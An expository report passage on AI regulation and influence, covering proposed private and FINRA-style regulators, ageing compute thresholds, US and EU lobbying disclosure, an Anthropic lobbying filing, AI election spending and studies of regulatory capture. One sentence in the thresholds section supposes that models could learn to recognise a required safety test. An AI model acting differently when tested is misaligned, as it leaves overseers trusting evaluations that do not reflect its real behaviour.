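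The danger would be greater in frontier AI, which has few customers. If six developers were split equally among three private regulators, a regulator would lose half its customers when one developer left. The government would also find it hard to check results, because catastrophes, unlike fraudulent payments, are too rare to count every month. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model will not suit every case. Clark's employer would be a customer in such a market, which is a reason to examine the safeguards closely but does not make the argument wrong.

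Some of the industry now supports a single body instead. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law and the SEC supervises it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

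### What an ageing threshold justifies

The evidence strongly supports a flexible trigger. A number chosen in 2023 should not be expected to identify the right models in 2028. The EU's approach is sensible in principle. It uses a number as a first filter but allows ordinary models to be exempted, dangerous smaller ones to be included, and the number itself to be changed. It would work better with a fixed date by which the Commission had to revise the number or publish its reasons for keeping it.

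The same evidence gives little support for making duties voluntary. SB 53's duty to report a serious incident within 15 days does not depend on how many operations trained the model. Making that duty optional would not cover a dangerous model that the threshold misses. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer can be exempted without releasing everyone else.

Duties can go out of date too, as a required safety test would if models learned to recognise it. But the 2022 pipeline directive dealt with such problems by letting companies propose their own methods while keeping the plans binding. Voluntary commitments make more sense in the early months of a technology, before lawmakers know which harms to look for. A shortage of regulators is also a real difficulty, since 36 people cannot examine 300 models closely, but it is a reason to hire more staff or raise the threshold.

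## What lobbying disclosures and other records of influence show

Public records document some of companies' efforts to influence lawmakers and regulators, and critics of the AI industry often cite them. In the United States, the main records are the quarterly reports that lobbyists file with Congress. These show who lobbied the federal government and roughly what it cost, but not what anyone asked for.

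### What American law makes public

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and other organisations that lobby to register and report every quarter. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person is a lobbyist for a client if they contact senior officials for it more than once and spend at least 20% of their time for it on lobbying over any three months. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less in a quarter. Each of its reports must give

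- the total it spent on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000;
- the general issue areas, such as defence, and the specific issues and bills;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies its lobbyists contacted; and
- the lobbyists' names, with the senior government jobs that new ones have held in the past 20 years.

Organisations don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much they spent on each issue. A company that spent $1 million on taxes and $10,000 on AI would report $1,010,000 and list both issues.

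The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts contacts with members of Congress and their staff, the White House and senior political appointees. It leaves out most career civil servants, who draft much of the text of federal rules. A company could spend months explaining its views to an agency's engineers without making a "lobbying contact" under the Act.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2018) also exempts testimony to Congress, published articles, written answers to an official's request for information, and comments filed in a public proceeding. Most of these exemptions make sense because the material is already public. Anyone could read OpenAI's 2025 request for federal preemption, but it probably didn't count as lobbying because it answered a public call for comments.

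Other omissions are harder to defend. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists strategic advice from former lawmakers, paid grassroots campaigns, public relations and polling as largely exempt from disclosure. In an example from the House guidance, a company that plans advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives must report the cost of the plan but not of the advertising space. This would leave out expenses like the airtime for the football-night commercial against the bank capital rules.

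Most federal reports leave out state lobbying, which states track through their own disclosure systems, so they contain little about the campaigns over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. However, a company may choose to calculate its federal total using tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies' totals are comparable only if both chose the same method on the form.

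The reports seem fairly accurate about what they cover. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of all such reports. About 22% of reports may not have properly listed a lobbyist's past government jobs. The law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, so its audit cannot show how many there are.

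### One filing, line by line

Anthropic (2026) filed its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 20 April. The table follows the numbered lines of the standard form.

| Line | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| 13. Expenses | $1,560,000 |
| 14. Accounting method | A, the Act's own definitions |
| 15. General issue areas | Computer industry, science and technology, defence |
| 16. Specific issues | Up to 16 entries per area, including export controls, military purchasing, children's online safety, energy, and AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" |
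| 17. Whom it contacted | House of Representatives, Senate, White House Office |
| 18. Lobbyists | Seven people, three of them new |
| 19. Foreign interests | None |
| 29. Lobbyists' criminal convictions | None |

Line 13 gives one figure for all lobbying spending. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that quarter over how the military could use its models (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). It may have spent most of the $1.56 million on that dispute and very little on AI safety rules, or the reverse. The issue areas don't show how the money was split, because Anthropic listed the same 16 entries under computing and science, and 11 of them again under defence.

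Line 16 names some bills, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, on which Anthropic lobbied about export controls and the copying of models through distillation. The company's public support for controls on chip exports suggests what it asked for, but readers have to learn of that support elsewhere. The entry on "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could cover a request for compulsory testing or for no rules at all. Under House guidance, the public should be able to identify the specific issue from an entry without outside information, and this one arguably falls short.

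Line 17 does not list the Pentagon, although Anthropic's dispute with it was one of the topics. The company may have taken its case to Congress and the White House instead. Its staff may also have spoken to Pentagon officials whom the Act does not cover, or in ways the Act exempts.

Line 18, which lists the new lobbyists' past government jobs, is the most informative. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026. The third had worked for a congressional committee years earlier. Former officials know whom to call, so hiring them is evidence of access. Lobbyists have to disclose such jobs only when they first appear for a client, so Anthropic's next *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the second quarter, lists the same three people without their old jobs.

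That second report covers seven issue areas, adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the contacts, and includes a new entry on "Artificial Intelligence Oversight". In June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The entry doesn't show whether the company lobbied for that proposal, since a company opposing it could have used the same wording.

### The European register

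The EU's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents the member states) and the Commission. A company must register to get certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a commissioner, but it has no general legal duty to do so.

| | American reports | EU register |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every quarter | Once a year |
| Spending | One total, to the nearest $10,000 | A range, such as €100,000 to €199,999 |
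| Subjects | Issues and bills | EU laws and policies the organisation tries to influence |
| Meetings | Only the institution contacted | Officials publish many meetings separately, with the date and topic |
| Position for or against | Not required | Not required |

The American figures are more precise and more up to date, but the EU publishes lobbying meetings. Commissioners and their closest advisers have had to list theirs since 2014, and the Commission extended the requirement to its other managers in 2025. A researcher can check whether an AI company met the officials responsible for the AI Act shortly before the Commission proposed to postpone it, whereas an American report would show only that the company had contacted, say, the Commerce Department during a given quarter.

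Both systems miss a lot of influence on technical rules. The EU register does not cover lobbying of national governments, so it would not show a French company asking its government to support a higher computing-power threshold. Neither system covers work on private standards committees such as JTC 21.

### Counting lobbyists and money

The most quoted figure about AI lobbying comes from Public Citizen, an American consumer group that wants stricter AI rules. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying records for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022.

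A lobbyist who spent the year on hospital payments and raised AI once counts as much as one who worked only on AI. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, and Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51, more than Amazon. Some of the growth may also come from companies now describing software as AI that they would have called something else in 2021. The method can also miss people. Tanglis and O’Grady point out that a lobbyist who reported only "energy infrastructure" may have worked on data centres.

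Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of pairings between a lobbyist and a client, and other organisations, such as unions and universities, for 18%. By this measure, officials hear most often from companies and their trade groups, but these clients want different things. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, whose members fear that AI companies will use their work without paying, spent more on lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did.

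Dollar figures for AI lobbying are less reliable because filers don't report spending by issue. Suppose a hospital chain pays a lobbying firm $90,000 in a quarter to work on Medicare payments, drug prices and AI. An analyst could count the whole fee as AI lobbying, or split it equally and count $30,000, even though the firm may have done only $5,000 worth of work on AI.

Bloomberg Government put AI lobbying at almost $130 million for 2025, with a record $37.2 million late in the year. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites another Bloomberg Government analysis, which found more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record. The two analyses must have counted different things, so the apparent jump of more than 40% from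 $37.2 million to $53 million may be mostly a change of method.

Company totals are firmer, but they cover every subject on which a company lobbied.

| Millions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first-quarter figures come from the April Axios article, and the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta lobbied on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, so its lead in spending does not show that it cares most about AI rules. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $20 million for 11 technology companies and their trade groups in the first quarter, and that total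 has the same limitation.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 article by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

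These percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending a combined $3.2 million, and Nvidia reported less than Anthropic, so the three can't have spent much more than $5 million. POGO may have added the amounts reported by outside lobbying firms. A company that uses the Act's own definitions must already include what it pays those firms in its own report, so adding the firms' reports would count some money twice. The growth rate could still be roughly right if POGO used the same method for every quarter.

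### Election money in 2026

Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the November midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

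The $180 million includes money from both sides of the debate over AI rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one light national framework instead of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The total is good evidence that the industry cares who wins, but it does not measure spending against regulation. Anthropic's donation contradicts an AI safety campaigner's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

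Campaign Legal Center also argues that earlier donations to President Trump's inauguration, which began in late 2024, brought the industry clear policy "returns." But the Republican platform had promised at least one of these, the revocation of Biden's AI order, in July 2024, before the donations began. The donations may have influenced later decisions, or the president may already have agreed with the donors.

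The industry's campaign spending does not seem to have won it many races in November. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that groups favouring safety rules had done well, and that AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

Win rates are a poor measure of influence. A group can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, and a group that had backed many Republicans would have done badly in a year when Democrats won both houses by wide margins, however much it spent. Campaign spending may also influence politicians it never targets. A senator who watches a colleague face $10 million of hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no record of the election would show it.

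### Three studies of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Asked how industry exerts influence, 15 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These counts reflect the views of a small group of informed people and do not measure how often each method was used or whether it worked. They still help show where to look, because lobbying reports contain very little about agenda-setting, the method the experts mentioned most.

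*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, sorts possible methods of capture into 27 types and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were trying to shape the public debate, for example by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and evading existing laws, such as copyright, or interpreting them in disputed ways.

Not all 249 instances are proven cases of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. An executive who argues that rules stifle innovation may be right, and a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily changed the law. Journalists also report conflict more often than routine meetings, so the sample probably overrepresents some methods of influence and misses others.

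A November study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of information capture, in which firms overwhelm a rulemaking with technical material. If that happens in AI policy, one would expect businesses to supply more evidence than other commenters.

The researchers collected 13,698 comments that people and organisations sent to ten federal agencies in 40 proceedings on AI. They removed very short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had marked by hand.

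For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. A small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

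That is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but it has limits. Information capture depends on volume, and comparing comments of equal length leaves out part of that volume. A company can also describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an agency may find those harder to check than a published paper. The study did not measure how agencies used what commenters supplied. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

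Comments are also the most visible form of influence. A company with a weak or commercially sensitive argument has good reason to make it in a private meeting instead, where the studies of comments and of news articles would miss it.

### What spending can prove

Lobbying reports can show that a company was interested in an issue, when its interest grew and whether it hired former officials. They are much weaker evidence that the lobbying worked. Supporters and opponents of a bill both file reports, and so do campaigners for stricter rules. One organisation's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for example, lists the risks of uncontrolled superintelligence among its subjects.

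Industries also spend more on lobbying when regulation threatens them, which makes simple comparisons of lobbying and outcomes misleading. Suppose Congress considers ten bills that hardly affect an industry and ten that would hurt it badly. Each harmless bill has a 10% chance of passing, so one passes. Each harmful bill would have a 60% chance, but the industry lobbies heavily and cuts it to 30%, so three pass instead of six. Someone who looked only at the records would find that the heavily lobbied bills passed three times as often as the others, and might conclude that the lobbying had failed, although it had stopped three bills.

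An increase in lobbying does not prove that lobbying prevented regulation, even when no law passes. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 168% between 2022 and 2025, and Congress passed no broad AI law. Tanglis and O’Grady conclude that the lobbying "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But the number of lobbyists would have risen even if they had no effect, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and legislators began to propose rules soon afterwards. Congress also fails to pass most bills, including many that no industry opposes. And in 2025, when there were more AI lobbyists than ever, the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws that part of the industry wanted.

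The third quarter of 2026 is also hard to interpret. POGO's total combines spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, which publicly asked for binding federal rules, with spending by Nvidia, whose chief executive wanted governments to regulate only actual harm. No federal law passed, so OpenAI and Anthropic's lobbying failed if they were sincere, though someone who doubts their sincerity could call it a success.

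Better records would help to settle such questions. Colorado already requires lobbyists to report whether they support, oppose or are only monitoring a bill, and Congress could require the same without making anyone reveal a private conversation. The White House office that reviews draft regulations also publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders, including who attended and any documents they handed over. Unlike spending totals, those documents could show which company asked for a particular change, for example to the cyber incident-reporting rule.
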